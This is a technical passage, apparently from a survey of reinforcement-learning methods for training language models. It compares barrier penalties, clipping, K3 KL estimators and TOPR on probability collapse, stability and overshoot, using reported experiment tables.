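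Wijesundara and colleagues limit their claims to cooperative teams with shared rewards and a central critic. They leave open how MARS would perform with independent rewards, learned communication or very large teams of different agents, and they did not test competitive settings. They note that users must still choose suitable target ratios, and suggest that future methods could adjust the ratios during training.

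### Bounded Ratio RL: gains without a barrier

Bounded Ratio RL tests whether pulling ratios back to a bounded target works better than clipping. Its theory uses a term that Ao and colleagues describe as log barriers, but its training loss contains no barrier, so its results aren't evidence for barrier penalties.

The table gives the final scores of their algorithm, BPO, and of PPO on robotics simulations and Atari games. The last column gives the scores of a method that learns from a large store of past experience, SAC for the first four tasks and DQN for the others.

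| Task | BPO | PPO | SAC or DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,871 | 4,230 | 6,162 |
| Humanoid | 1,570 | 781 | 6,806 |
| Hopper | 3,505 | 2,498 | 3,015 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 362 | 103 |
| Breakout | 375 | 360 | 253 |
| Pong | 20.6 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| Boxing | 94.7 | 95.7 | 92.5 |
| Asterix | 11,248 | 9,472 | 7,123 |

BPO clearly beat PPO on four tasks and was close to it on the rest. Its advantage on Humanoid varied greatly between seeds, and both methods scored far below SAC on that task. In separate tests of walking on rough ground, BPO did much better than PPO on the G1 humanoid robot and slightly better on another humanoid and a four-legged robot.

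BPO and PPO often used different settings. On Ant, BPO's learning rate was about five times PPO's, and its ε was 0.3 instead of 0.1. On the G1, BPO made ten passes over each batch and PPO made five. Reusing data more may be a benefit of BPO, but these comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from the loss itself. Hopper is a cleaner test because the methods' shared settings all matched except one used to estimate advantages, and BPO still scored 40 percent higher.

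Ao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME and AMC competition problems. They used test-time reinforcement learning, which trains on the test questions and treats the model's most common answer as correct. The language-model version of BPO kept its gains with a wider range and more passes over the data, while GRPO became unstable. Ao and colleagues present these results as learning curves, without a table of final accuracies.

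When a ratio is far below its target, BPO pushes it back even more weakly than the quadratic penalty does. BPO's gains therefore suggest that training can become more stable without a strong push away from zero. On the robotics tasks, BPO's ratios were also steadier than PPO's, most noticeably on the tasks where BPO scored better.

### An early test of a logarithmic barrier

PPO-B, the 2018 method that places a logarithmic barrier at a distance limit, also did better than PPO on many tasks. Zeng and Zhang compared the two on 49 Atari games and seven robotics tasks, with three runs each. Over the last 100 episodes, PPO-B had the higher average reward on 34 games and five robotics tasks. Over all of training, it had the higher average on 27 games and three robotics tasks.

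The differences were large in both directions. PPO-B scored 4,373 against 1,296 on Gopher, but 4,827 against 18,900 on BattleZone. Zeng and Zhang had chosen PPO-B's two new settings using the same seven robotics tasks, so the Atari results are the fairer test. Because PPO-B's barrier gives rare actions almost no protection, these results provide little evidence about probability collapse.

### Barriers on the old-policy ratio in language models

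MARS itself does not appear to have a published test on a language model. The closest experiment on a per-token barrier comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. They compare two penalties on the distance from the old policy, with a weight β. One uses KL(π_old‖π), which gives the per-sample surrogate

r·A − β·(r − 1 − log r)

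The other uses KL(π‖π_old), which gives

r·A − β·(r·log r − r)

Only the first contains a barrier, so this is nearly a direct comparison.

The experiments used Qwen models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, trained on maths problems. Each penalty had two implementations, one that differentiates the surrogate directly and one in the style of REINFORCE. Without clipping, both have the same gradient. The table gives the best accuracy during training, in percent, with a context length of 8,000 tokens.

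| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.0 | 40.6 | 93.0 |
| DAPO | 57.4 | 47.4 | 94.3 |
| Barrier, direct | 61.8 | 48.7 | 95.2 |
| No barrier, direct | 52.6 | 49.4 | 95.4 |
| Barrier, REINFORCE style | 59.6 | 50.3 | 94.7 |
| No barrier, REINFORCE style | 57.8 | 52.1 | 94.7 |

The penalty with a barrier scored higher than the one without on AIME 2024 and lower on AIME 2025. In the REINFORCE style, both penalties average 54.9 percent over the two tests. The direct versions differ more, but changing only the implementation of the penalty without a barrier moved its AIME 2024 score by 5.2 points. Each test has just 30 problems, so small differences mean little. The reported scores are also inconsistent, since the direct version without a barrier has a higher final score on AIME 2025 (52.6) than the best score in the table.

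The barrier may also have had little to do. All versions used clipping, with a lower limit of 0.8 and an upper limit of 1.28, so bad samples already stopped pushing their tokens down below r = 0.8. How early the barrier starts to pull a ratio back depends on β. For A = −1, the barrier surrogate has its optimum at

r = β / (1 + β)

When the barrier's weight β is 4, the barrier outweighs a bad score once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one falls below 0.8. When β is 0.01, the ratio must fall below about 0.01, so a token could lose 99 percent of its probability first. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy, entropy and answer length, but not how many tokens had very low ratios.

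A second test uses another barrier, the squared log-ratio, on whole answers. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* studies PMD-MEAN, the method used for the Kimi models. For each answer, it minimizes

½·(log r − A/τ)²

where A is the reward minus the average reward and τ sets how far the policy should move.

At a staleness of 16, PMD-MEAN averaged up to 19.6 percent on two AIME tests with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 13.8 percent for both GRPO and GSPO. Training on fresh samples reached 18.5 percent but took about 4.6 times as long per token. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, PMD-MEAN reached 44.0 percent and GRPO 32.2 percent, but GSPO, which clips the whole answer's ratio, did as well as PMD-MEAN. A barrier on whole answers can therefore support training on fairly stale data.

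The same paper shows that a barrier doesn't guarantee stability. PMD-PART has the same squared penalty but a different target for log r, which requires estimating the average of exp(R/τ) from a few sampled answers. It was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much larger τ. With rewards of 0 and 1, a success rate of 10 percent and τ = 0.05, exact training would leave wrong answers with about 11 percent of their old probability under PMD-MEAN, but only 0.000002 percent under PMD-PART. The squared loss penalizes any deviation from its target, so if the target probability is almost zero, the loss pushes the probability down to it.

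The paper attributes PMD-MEAN's stability mainly to stronger limits on large changes in probability, not to keeping probabilities above zero. It proves that PMD-MEAN has the same exact optimum as maximizing reward with penalties on KL(π‖π_old) and χ²(π‖π_old). Both penalties remain finite when an answer's probability falls to zero. The χ² penalty strongly discourages large increases in probability, especially when few answers succeed.

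The search-agent experiments of Deng and colleagues provide the clearest case of a barrier preventing training collapse in a language model, although their penalty protected only answers with good or neutral scores. Çağatan and colleagues needed to change only one line of existing training code to add the quadratic penalty. The missing experiment, which would replace that penalty with the one from MARS, should be similarly easy to set up.

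### Would the multi-agent gains transfer?

The MARS results are a good reason to test its penalty on language models, but a weak basis for predicting the size of any gain, partly because language models have many more actions. An agent in PaxMen has five moves, and a batch usually contains many similar situations, so most of the moves get sampled. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and a particular text position may occur only once in a batch. If "yet" has a probability of 0.01 at that position, it would then go unsampled, and so unprotected, 99 percent of the time.

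Together, rare tokens also make up a substantial part of a language model's distribution. Qi and colleagues argue that controlling the ratio restricts these tokens too much and common tokens too little, which makes learning slower and less stable. A barrier on the ratio has the same imbalance. It also protects a rare typo as strongly as a rare but useful word. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* proposes a way to avoid protecting both equally.

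In that 2025 paper, the penalty applies only to badly scored tokens that are among the least likely in the batch, except those that a filter classes as noise. It becomes large as a token's probability approaches zero, but it compares the policy with the filtered distribution rather than the old policy.

Answer length also matters. The agents in the MARS experiments collected data 128 steps at a time, while the PMD-MEAN runs allowed answers of 8,192 or 20,480 tokens. If every action's ratio is 0.99, the product is 0.28 over 128 steps but about 10⁻³⁶ over 8,192. No single ratio is low enough for a barrier to react, yet the current policy would almost never write the whole answer. Tian and colleagues found that later tokens caused most of the damage once an earlier one had collapsed, so keeping each token's ratio near 1 may not be enough for long answers.

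The noise in the advantage also has different sources in team training and in GRPO. In a team, an action that scored badly because of a teammate may become useful once the teammate improves, so there is a strong reason to keep it available. In GRPO, the noise comes from small groups and from scores shared by all the steps in an answer. A barrier could still limit the damage from one unlucky group. But if correct steps often appear in wrong answers, or the scoring program repeatedly rejects a correct answer, the bad scores return with each new batch and the barrier only slows the decline in probability.

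Finally, the multi-agent methods reused their data more than language-model training typically does. The search allowed two to eight passes over each batch, with the batch split into two to eight parts, for a staleness of 4 to 64. Tian and colleagues found no extreme ratios among badly scored tokens at a staleness of 4, so a barrier is more likely to help when training reuses each batch for dozens or hundreds of updates.

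## What do barriers cost in stability and speed?

A barrier strong enough to lift a ratio away from zero can push it far past its target in a single update. Barriers also slow the removal of actions that really are bad, and a barrier tied to a fixed reference policy keeps some of those actions permanently. The size of these effects depends on how heavily training weights the barrier and how fast its force grows near zero. For language models, the evidence is mixed and comes mostly from one penalty, the K3 estimator.

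### How a restoring force overshoots

The earlier recovery times were calculated as if training moved continuously. Here, each update instead changes log r by 0.1 for every unit of restoring force. The table shows r after one update for a badly scored sample (A = −1) that starts at r = 0.01, with each penalty weighted to put the optimum at r = 0.8.

| Penalty | Force at r = 0.01 | Ratio after one update |
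|---|---|---|
| (r − 1)², as in SPO | 0.04 | 0.010 |
| r − 1 − log r | 3.95 | 0.015 |
| (log r)² | 16.5 | 0.052 |
| r + 1/r − 2, as in MARS | 178 | about 520,000 |

SPO's penalty barely moves the ratio, and the two logarithmic barriers make steady progress. MARS multiplies the ratio by about 50 million.

The overshoot begins abruptly as the starting ratio falls. With the same step size, MARS takes a ratio of 0.1 to 0.57, which is a good correction, but it takes 0.05 to 1.7 and 0.03 to 11. A smaller step only lowers the ratio at which the overshoot begins. With a step of 0.01 per unit of force, MARS safely takes a ratio of 0.01 to 0.06, but it takes 0.001 to about 50,000.

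The squared log-ratio avoids this problem because its force is proportional to the distance in log r, so a step size that works near the target also works far from it. The force of the logarithmic barrier r − 1 − log r never exceeds 4, so an update of this size can't raise log r by more than 0.4.

With MARS, the barrier resists the ratio's fall all the way down, so a gradual decline would normally stop well above 0.05, before reaching the dangerous range. The risk comes from sudden falls, which one oversized step or a burst of pressure from other samples could cause. MARS matched or beat clipping and the quadratic penalty overall in the eight environments where Wijesundara and colleagues tested it, so any such falls did not cancel its benefits there.

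### What softmax and the optimizer change

The ratio for "yet" can't reach 520,000. Its old probability is 0.01 and its new probability can't exceed 1, so the ratio is at most 100. At r = 0.01, "yet" has a probability of 0.0001. Raising its logit by 17.8 increases that probability to about 0.9998, so one update meant to protect a badly scored token would still make the model choose it almost every time.

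The barrier would then be slow to correct the error. At r = 100, MARS pushes log r down with a force of 278, but the push on the logit is multiplied by 1 − π, now about 0.0002, which reduces it to about 0.05. Most of the correction would have to come from other samples from the same context.

Training programs usually limit such jumps, often with gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds a set limit. This is separate from PPO's clipping of the ratio. Zhang and colleagues, who developed ANO, used a limit of 0.5 in their games and robotics experiments.

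Gradient clipping prevents the jump but also shrinks the other samples' contribution to the update. Suppose a batch normally has a gradient of length 1, and one barrier term raises it to 50. With a limit of 0.5, clipping multiplies the whole gradient by 0.01 instead of 0.5, so the rest of the batch contributes a fiftieth of what it would have without that one sample.

Adaptive optimizers limit the jump differently. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. With the usual averaging factors of 0.9 and 0.999, a sudden spike of any size can move a parameter by only about 3.2 times the learning rate in the first update. Momentum then keeps moving the parameter in progressively smaller steps, for a total of about 32 times the learning rate.

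The spike also stays in the average of squares for a long time. A spike 178 times the parameter's usual gradient shrinks later updates to that parameter to about a sixth of their normal size, and they are still less than half their normal size after 2,000 more updates. With these safeguards, an extreme barrier force is more likely to slow or distort learning than to produce an absurd ratio.

### K3, a barrier already in common use

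Many language-model runs already contain a barrier of the MARS type, although their designers added it for a different purpose. GRPO penalizes the distance KL(π‖π_ref) from a reference policy, and programs usually estimate this distance from the sampled tokens. Let ρ = π/π_ref be a token's probability relative to the reference. The three common estimators are

K1 = log ρ

K2 = ½·(log ρ)²

K3 = 1/ρ − 1 + log ρ

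On samples from the current policy, K1 and K3 both average to the true divergence. K3 is popular because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

As ρ approaches zero, the term 1/ρ makes K3 grow without limit. Subtracting β·K3 from the objective pushes the log-probability of a sampled token up with a force of

β·(1/ρ − 1)

K3's gradient weight is 99β when a token's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its reference value. The weights in K3 and MARS both grow as 1/r, where r is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference policy for K3, or the old policy for MARS. MARS's weight also scales with the advantage, while K3 acts on every sampled token regardless of its score.

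On fresh samples, the large forces are rare. Suppose the reference gives "yet" a probability of 0.01 and the current policy gives it 0.0001. The model then writes "yet" about once in 10,000 attempts, and each time K3 pushes it up with a force of 99β, so the average push is only about 0.01β per attempt. If the policy's probability falls to 0.000001, the average hardly changes, but it now comes from one push of 9,999β per million attempts. The gradient therefore gets noisier as the token becomes rarer.

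Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that the average gradient of K3 on fresh samples equals the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), even though K3 estimates the value of KL(π‖π_ref). The gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) does not vanish as an action becomes rare, so K3 acts as a barrier.

### DeepSeek's correction removes the barrier

Reusing data makes the large forces common. Suppose the old policy gave "yet" a probability of 0.01, so about one in a hundred stored samples from this context is "yet". If its current probability has fallen to 0.0001, K3 applies a force of 99β to each stored "yet". The average force over all the stored samples from this context is about β, a hundred times what fresh samples would give.

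DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, identifies this as a source of unstable training. When sampled tokens are much less likely under the current policy than under the reference, K3 gives them disproportionately large weights with no upper bound. The resulting noisy updates accumulate and make later samples worse. DeepSeek's correction multiplies K3 by the probability ratio r = π/π_old:

r · (1/ρ − 1 + log ρ)

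Differentiating the product, including r, cancels the 1/ρ terms. The upward force becomes

−β · r · log ρ

The table compares this force with those of K3 and K2 for the case where β = 1 and the old policy and the reference both gave "yet" a probability of 0.01.

| Current probability of "yet" | K3 | Corrected K3 | K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 0.23 | 2.3 |
| 0.0001 | 99 | 0.046 | 4.6 |
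| 0.000001 | 9,999 | 0.0009 | 9.2 |

The correction makes the average gradient match that of KL(π‖π_ref) at each sampled position, but it also removes the barrier. The corrected penalty's force shrinks as r falls, like that of the penalty r·log r − r + 1 from the earlier comparison. DeepSeek gave up protection against zero probabilities in exchange for a less noisy gradient. On stored samples, K2 lies between the corrected and uncorrected penalties, because its force keeps growing as r falls, but only slowly.

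DeepSeek supports the change with the gradient argument but does not present runs comparing training with and without it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also states that the best KL penalty strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

### What happens when the ratio covers a whole answer

The clearest experimental failure of K3 comes from diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in the tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. These models have no simple probability for each next token, so *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats a whole answer as one action and uses an estimated lower bound on its log-probability.

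A model was trained on Sudoku puzzles with each of the three estimators. With K3, rewards stayed low throughout. With K1, the model made some progress, then its rewards fluctuated wildly and fell to zero. With K2, training was stable and reached the highest reward.

Ou and colleagues attribute the failure of K3 to its exponential. K3 contains 1/ρ, and for a whole answer ρ is the exponential of a difference in log-probability that grows with length. If each token in a 256-token answer is 5 percent less likely than under the reference, the force from K3 is about 500,000β, compared with about 13β from K2, although no single token has changed much. Errors in the estimated log-probability make this worse, since an error of 2 changes 1/ρ by a factor of about 7.

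This experiment is evidence against a barrier that grows as 1/ρ on whole answers, but not against barriers in general, because K2, a squared log-ratio, also grows without limit on a stored answer. K1 is not a barrier. Used as a penalty in the loss, it pushes down the log-probability of every sampled answer with a constant force β. These pushes cancel on average when samples are fresh, but on reused data they act like the constant push of A·log π, described earlier as a cause of runaway suppression.

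### Where K3 trains stably

K3 has a better record with ordinary language models, which assign a probability to each token. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with fresh samples. They compared K1 and K3 in the loss, where the estimator is differentiated directly, and in the reward, where it is only a number that lowers the score.

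| Estimator | In the loss | In the reward |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Unstable | Stable |
| K3 | Stable | Collapsed |

Training with K3 in the loss was stable even though its gradient is biased. K1 in the reward, the only one of the four setups with an unbiased gradient, did better on both the maths tests and science questions outside the training domain.

The formula suggests why training collapsed with K3 in the reward. If a sampled token's probability falls to a hundredth of its reference value, its K3 value is 94. With K3 in the loss, training lowers this value by making the token more likely. In the reward, the same value is a penalty of 94β on the whole answer containing the token, so training makes the token even less likely.

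K3 has a different weakness on tokens that have become more likely. Its downward force on them never exceeds β, while the true KL gradient's force is β·log ρ, which is 2.3β at ρ = 10 and 4.6β at ρ = 100. Verma (2026) warns in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that K3 in the loss barely regularizes training even with a reasonable β. This is consistent with DeepSeek's concern about excessive weights, since K3 is weak on tokens that have risen and very strong on tokens that have fallen far. Fresh samples contain many more tokens that have risen.

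The effect on accuracy also varies. Yao and colleagues compared GRPO with and without a KL penalty in the loss, and they describe K3 as the common choice for this penalty. They measured the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the penalty raised this share on all six maths benchmarks, including from 29 to 47 percent on AIME 2024. For the 30-billion-parameter model, it lowered the share on all six, usually by one to four percentage points.

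### Ring-Zero: collapse after removing the penalty

The strongest case for keeping K3 comes from a much larger project, *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which trained a trillion-parameter base model to reason by reinforcement learning, without using human-written solutions. The first stage used K3 with β = 0.0001 and replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps.

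In a test on a smaller version of the model, with 104 billion parameters, the penalty kept the gap between the training and inference engines' log-probabilities under control, and the reward rose steadily. Without the penalty, the gap kept growing, entropy collapsed and the reward eventually crashed.

The first stage initially made 16 updates from each batch and later made 8, so K3 was applied to reused data without DeepSeek's correction. K3's small weight, β, may explain why its unbounded force did no visible harm. When a token has fallen to one hundredth of its reference probability (ρ = 0.01), the force is 0.01 with Ring-Zero's β and about 4 with the original GRPO run's β of 0.04. With Ring-Zero's β, the force reaches 1 only when the token has fallen to one ten-thousandth of its reference probability.

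The same calculation shows that the barrier did little to restrain ordinary bad samples. Ring-Zero's objective pushes a badly scored token's probability down with a force of r·|A| and has no lower clipping limit. If the old policy equals the reference and A = −1, this push balances K3 where r² is about β, which gives r = 0.01. A token could therefore lose 99 percent of its probability before the barrier outweighed the push.

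Removing K3 also removed all its other effects, including the modest pull on every token that has moved away from the reference. Tang and colleagues did not replace it with K2 or a corrected K3. They tracked the engine gap, entropy and reward, but not the ratios of badly scored tokens. The experiment therefore shows that this run needed an anchor, but not that the anchor had to be a barrier.

Later stages remained stable without the KL penalty too. After the first stage, the researchers trained the base model on shortened correct solutions from the first-stage model, which also narrowed the engine gap. They then dropped the penalty and averaged the loss over each answer's length.

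### ANO: bounded feedback that fades

Anchored Neighborhood Optimization (ANO) follows the opposite principle from a barrier. Zhang and colleagues argue that no single sample should dominate an update, and that samples with the most extreme ratios should have the least influence because their advantage estimates are the least reliable. The idea comes from robust statistics, where some estimators give distant outliers almost no weight.

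ANO replaces r in the surrogate with a curve G(r). The slope of this curve, which they call the gain, multiplies the ordinary gradient with respect to r. For a well-scored sample, the gain is

G′(r) = κ₊·ν·(1 − E) / ((1 + E)·(E + ν)), with E = exp(a·(r − 1 − ε))

The user chooses three settings, and the constants a and ν follow from them:

- ε places the target ratio at 1 + ε, where the gain is zero.
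- κ₊ is the upper limit of the gain.
- κ₋ is its lowest value, which sets the strongest pull back.

The gain is 1 at r = 1, so the first update on a batch is the same as in PPO. As r rises, the gain falls to zero at the target and turns negative beyond it, which pulls the ratio back. It then returns toward zero. For badly scored samples, ANO mirrors the curve, using the gain G′(2 − r), so the target is 1 − ε.

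The table shows the resulting force on log r for ε = 0.2, κ₊ = 10 and κ₋ = −1.5, the settings that worked best on Atari games. The first two columns are for A = −1 and a target of 0.8, and the others are for A = 1 and a target of 1.2. A positive force pushes the ratio up.

| Method | Bad sample, r = 0.01 | Bad sample, r = 0.1 | Good sample, r = 2 | Good sample, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
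| SPO | 0.04 | 0.35 | −8 | −440 |
| ANO | 0.015 | 0.15 | −3.0 | −0.0001 |
| MARS | 178 | 17.5 | −2.9 | −22 |

The argument for bounded feedback mainly concerns ratios far above 1. SPO's force of −440 at r = 10 is the kind of outlier that ANO eliminates. Below 1, SPO's slope in r is already bounded, and the pull in r from ANO's mirrored curve is still close to its maximum at r = 0. As with SPO, ANO's force on a collapsed token is tiny because a change in log r changes r very little when r is small.

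A barrier can have bounded feedback if the bound applies to the force on log r. The logarithmic barrier r − 1 − log r has a force that levels off at 4 near zero, yet its penalty is infinite at r = 0. The two principles conflict when the force must also fade near zero, because a force that fades quickly adds up to only a finite penalty. Fading is reasonable if the ratio is very low because the sample is no longer relevant. But if earlier updates suppressed a useful action by mistake, the sample may be the only thing in the batch that can restore that action.

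### What the learning-rate test shows

Zhang and colleagues ran the learning-rate test mentioned earlier on six simulated robotics tasks, with five seeds each. The scores are averages of the middle half of the runs, and a score of 1 matches an expert policy.

| Method | Learning rate 0.0003 | Learning rate 0.001 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANO | 0.930 | 0.923 | −0.9% |
| SPO | 0.925 | 0.864 | −6.6% |
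| PPO | 0.919 | 0.418 | −54.5% |

SPO is the most informative comparison for the design principle because it pulls ratios back with an unbounded force and still lost only 6.6 percent. Most of PPO's disadvantage therefore seems to come from not pulling ratios back at all. Bounding the pull accounts for the much smaller difference between SPO and ANO.

The test included no barrier, so it can't show how MARS would respond to large steps. All the methods also used Adam and gradient clipping, which already reduce the effect of very large gradients. Repeating the test without them would test the overshoot argument more directly, although few people train that way.

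Bounding the force made no clear difference in an experiment on a language model. Zhang and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to summarize Reddit posts, with one run per method, and used another language model to grade 300 summaries from each on a ten-point scale. ANO averaged 7.58, SPO 7.43 and PPO 6.76. The gap between ANO and SPO was small enough that they counted as equivalent in a statistical test.

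### Slower removal of bad actions

Some badly scored actions should be removed, and a barrier slows their removal. Suppose a model has a harmful habit with probability 0.5, and the habit correctly receives a bad score in every batch. If training reaches the target ratio in each batch, reducing that probability to 0.001 takes 28 batches with a target of 0.8, nine with a target of 0.5, and three with a target of 0.1.

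PPO's clipping takes effect at the same point as a barrier, but it only stops a bad sample from lowering its own probability ratio any further. Updates from other samples can still lower that ratio, and a barrier opposes those updates. Rewarding a better action normally helps remove the bad one by reducing its probability, but a barrier cancels part of that reduction.

Below the target, a badly scored sample makes its action more likely, as a well-scored sample would. With A = −1 and a MARS target of 0.8, a sample at r = 0.5 pushes its action up with a force of 2.2, more than twice the push from a fresh sample with A = +1. The force scales with |A|, so the worst answers are pushed up hardest. In a network with shared parameters, this could make similar mistakes more likely elsewhere.

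Noisy scores add a further delay. Suppose an action gets an advantage of −1 in 60 percent of its samples and +1 in the rest, for an average of −0.2. PPO's clipped objective for this action has its optimum at r = 0.8. With MARS targets of 0.8 and 1.25, the optimum is at 0.96, because the samples' penalties add up while their scores partly cancel. If each batch reaches its optimum, halving the action's probability takes about 3 batches with clipping and 16 with MARS. The delay is useful when the negative average is due to chance, but it only slows learning when the action really is slightly worse.

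These delays apply when training moves far enough on each batch to reach the target. With one to four small updates per batch, most ratios stay close to 1, where the penalty has almost no gradient, so the barrier slows training very little.

### The bias of a permanent barrier

A barrier tied to a fixed reference policy creates a permanent bias, because it keeps some probability on every action the reference could take, including the bad ones. A barrier on the old-policy ratio avoids this because its reference point moves with each batch.

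For K3 on fresh samples, an action that earns 1 less than the others settles at about

β/(1 + β) times its reference probability

With β = 0.04, that is roughly 4 percent. If the reference puts 1 percent of its probability on such bad tokens at every position, the trained policy would still put about 0.04 percent on them. Over 1,000 tokens, about a third of answers would contain at least one. More training wouldn't help, because the policy is already at the optimum of its objective. With Ring-Zero's β of 0.0001, only about one answer in a thousand would contain a bad token.

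A smaller β reduces the bias and the protection by the same factor, so it can't separate useful rare tokens from harmful ones. Replacing the reference regularly, as Tang and colleagues did, removes the permanent bias, but a useful action can then disappear over several rounds.

### More settings to tune

MARS requires two target ratios, whereas PPO's clip requires only ε, and each target also fixes the strength of the barrier. For A = −1, a target of 0.5 gives a force of about 33 at r = 0.01, a target of 0.8 gives 178, and a target of 0.95 gives more than 900. Choosing a target that keeps updates small therefore makes the response to outliers much stronger, unless the optimizer limits it. A separate cap on the force would break this link but would add a third setting.

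ANO sets the target separately from the strength of the pull, but tuning its three settings takes many runs. Zhang and colleagues compared only two pairs of values for κ₊ and κ₋, because testing one pair across three values of ε, 40 Atari games and five seeds takes 600 runs. The best ε was 0.2 on Atari and 0.3 on the robotics tasks. With ε = 0.2 on the robotics tasks, ANO scored 0.876, below the 0.919 of well-tuned PPO.

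The choices for K3 include the weight β, whether to put the penalty in the loss, whether to correct it for old samples, and how often to replace the reference. The weight alone differs by a factor of 400 between the original GRPO run and Ring-Zero. Since the barrier's force is proportional to β, two runs described as using "a K3 penalty" may apply very different forces to a token whose probability is close to zero.

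## What else can limit the damage from negative samples?

A barrier reverses the downward push on a badly scored sample's probability before its probability ratio r gets close to zero. Other methods let the push fade, stop it or rescale it, and several have trained language models better than PPO's clipping. Most still allow a rare token's probability to fall to zero. Their success suggests that large falls in the probability of common tokens often harm training more than the loss of rare tokens does.

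### TOPR lets the push fade

Le Roux and colleagues developed Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) for training that reuses stored answers heavily. TOPR treats a whole answer as one action, with r as the ratio for the whole answer, and multiplies the gradient A·∇ log π by a weight:

- 1 for a good answer
- min(r, 1) for a bad answer

Below r = 1, a bad answer gets the same gradient as under the surrogate r·A. This gradient shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, but the objective is still highest at r = 0. The cap of 1 affects only bad answers that have become more likely, which would otherwise dominate the update.

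TOPR protects individual tokens more than this suggests because it uses the ratio of the whole answer. Suppose a bad answer contains ten rare tokens, each with its own logit, and training runs continuously on it with A = −1. In the idealized case used earlier, weighting each token by its own ratio reduces all ten ratios to 0.01 by t = 100. TOPR's weight is the product of the ten ratios, so the push fades much sooner, and each ratio is still about 0.5 at t = 100. The weight also applies to every token in the answer, so tokens after a collapsed one no longer get the full push that Tian and colleagues linked to training collapse.

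TOPR always gives good answers their full weight. If the ratio of a good answer with A = 1 has fallen to 0.01, TOPR brings it back to r = 1 in 4.6 units of time, compared with 99 under r·A. To restore a token, TOPR needs a good answer that contains it, whereas a barrier can use badly scored samples of that token.

Le Roux and colleagues prove that the weight on bad answers must be able to fall to zero. A small positive lower limit a only delays the runaway fall in probability. Once r falls to a, the push against the answer stops weakening, and its term in the objective grows with −a·log r, which has no upper limit. The model eventually degenerates as it does under A·log π. With a = 0.1 and A = −1, r is 0.00001 at t = 100 and about 10⁻⁴⁴ at t = 1,000, compared with 0.01 and 0.001 when the weight has no lower limit.

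### What a baseline does on old data

A lower baseline can also stabilize A·log π, but it does so by reducing the weight of wrong answers. Proposition 3.1 in the TOPR paper explains why. With rewards R and a baseline c, training on samples from the old policy minimizes, apart from a constant,

P·KL(good‖π) − N·KL(bad‖π) − c·KL(π_old‖π)

Here "good" is the old policy's distribution over answers with positive rewards, weighted by the size of the reward, and "bad" is the same for negative rewards. P and N are the total weights of the two groups. The first term pulls the policy toward the good answers, and the second pushes it away from the bad ones without limit. The third term pulls the policy toward the old data if c is negative and pushes it away if c is positive. On fresh samples, π equals π_old and the third term has no gradient, so the baseline doesn't affect the average update.

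With rewards of +1 and −1, a baseline of −0.5 gives right answers a weight of 1.5 and wrong answers a weight of −0.5. This weakens the push away from wrong answers, but the objective still has no upper limit. Only a baseline of −1 or lower gives it one, and at −1 wrong answers have zero weight, so the model learns nothing from them.

TOPR's objective has an upper limit without this sacrifice, so the baseline can serve another purpose, which is to set how much of the total weight goes to right answers. If a share p of the answers is right, their effective share is

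p·(1 − c) / (1 + (1 − 2p)·c)

When half the answers are right, a baseline c of 0.8 gives right answers an effective share of 10 percent. Setting c to the average reward, as GRPO does for each group, always makes their share 50 percent.

Le Roux and colleagues found that TOPR worked best with an effective share of about 10 to 20 percent, on both the school-level problems of GSM8K and the competition problems of MATH. Arnal and colleagues recommend the opposite for A·log π, where a baseline below the average reward made training more stable. The difference makes sense because TOPR's push on bad answers fades, unlike that of A·log π.

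### TOPR's results and later tests

The main experiments used the Llama 3 8B setup in which A·log π had collapsed on GSM8K, and a similar setup for MATH with 32 stored answers per problem. Neither used a KL penalty. On GSM8K, PPO soon stopped improving because most samples had left its clipping range. Direct Preference Optimization did better than PPO but much worse than TOPR. TOPR also sharply reduced the number of outputs that failed to state an answer. On MATH, it nearly doubled the base model's single-attempt accuracy.

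Wrong answers were important to this gain. Training with TOPR on only right answers was stable but produced a substantially less accurate model, and the difference came mostly from problems that the model rarely or never solved. In a longer experiment that generated new answers in each round, Le Roux and colleagues kept just one right answer per problem and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. GSM8K accuracy reached 79.6 percent, compared with 75.4 percent when they sampled answers uniformly.

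Giving right answers full weight helped when their effective share was small. The model then tended to lower the probability of most stored answers, including the right ones. TOPR recovered from this, but a version that also used min(r, 1) for right answers did not. With more right answers, the two versions performed about equally, and the version without full weight had the best single result.

Later tests were less favourable to TOPR. *Part II* (2025), a paper on the ROLL Flash training system, compared TOPR with GRPO and other methods on Qwen3-8B-Base, using answers from a model up to 2 or 8 updates old. All the methods performed about as well as training on fresh samples, but TOPR has little chance to show an advantage on data this recent. The paper also introduces Weighted TOPR, which adjusts the balance between good and bad answers.

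In *It's Not You, It's Clipping*, Dwyer, Sobey and Chapman (2026) combined TOPR with GRPO's advantages on a model with half a billion parameters. Training collapsed, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 16.9 percent before training to 2.8 percent at the end. They suspect that subtracting the group average caused the collapse. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the subtraction gives right answers an effective share of 50 percent, and TOPR trained well in the original experiments with about two thirds right answers.

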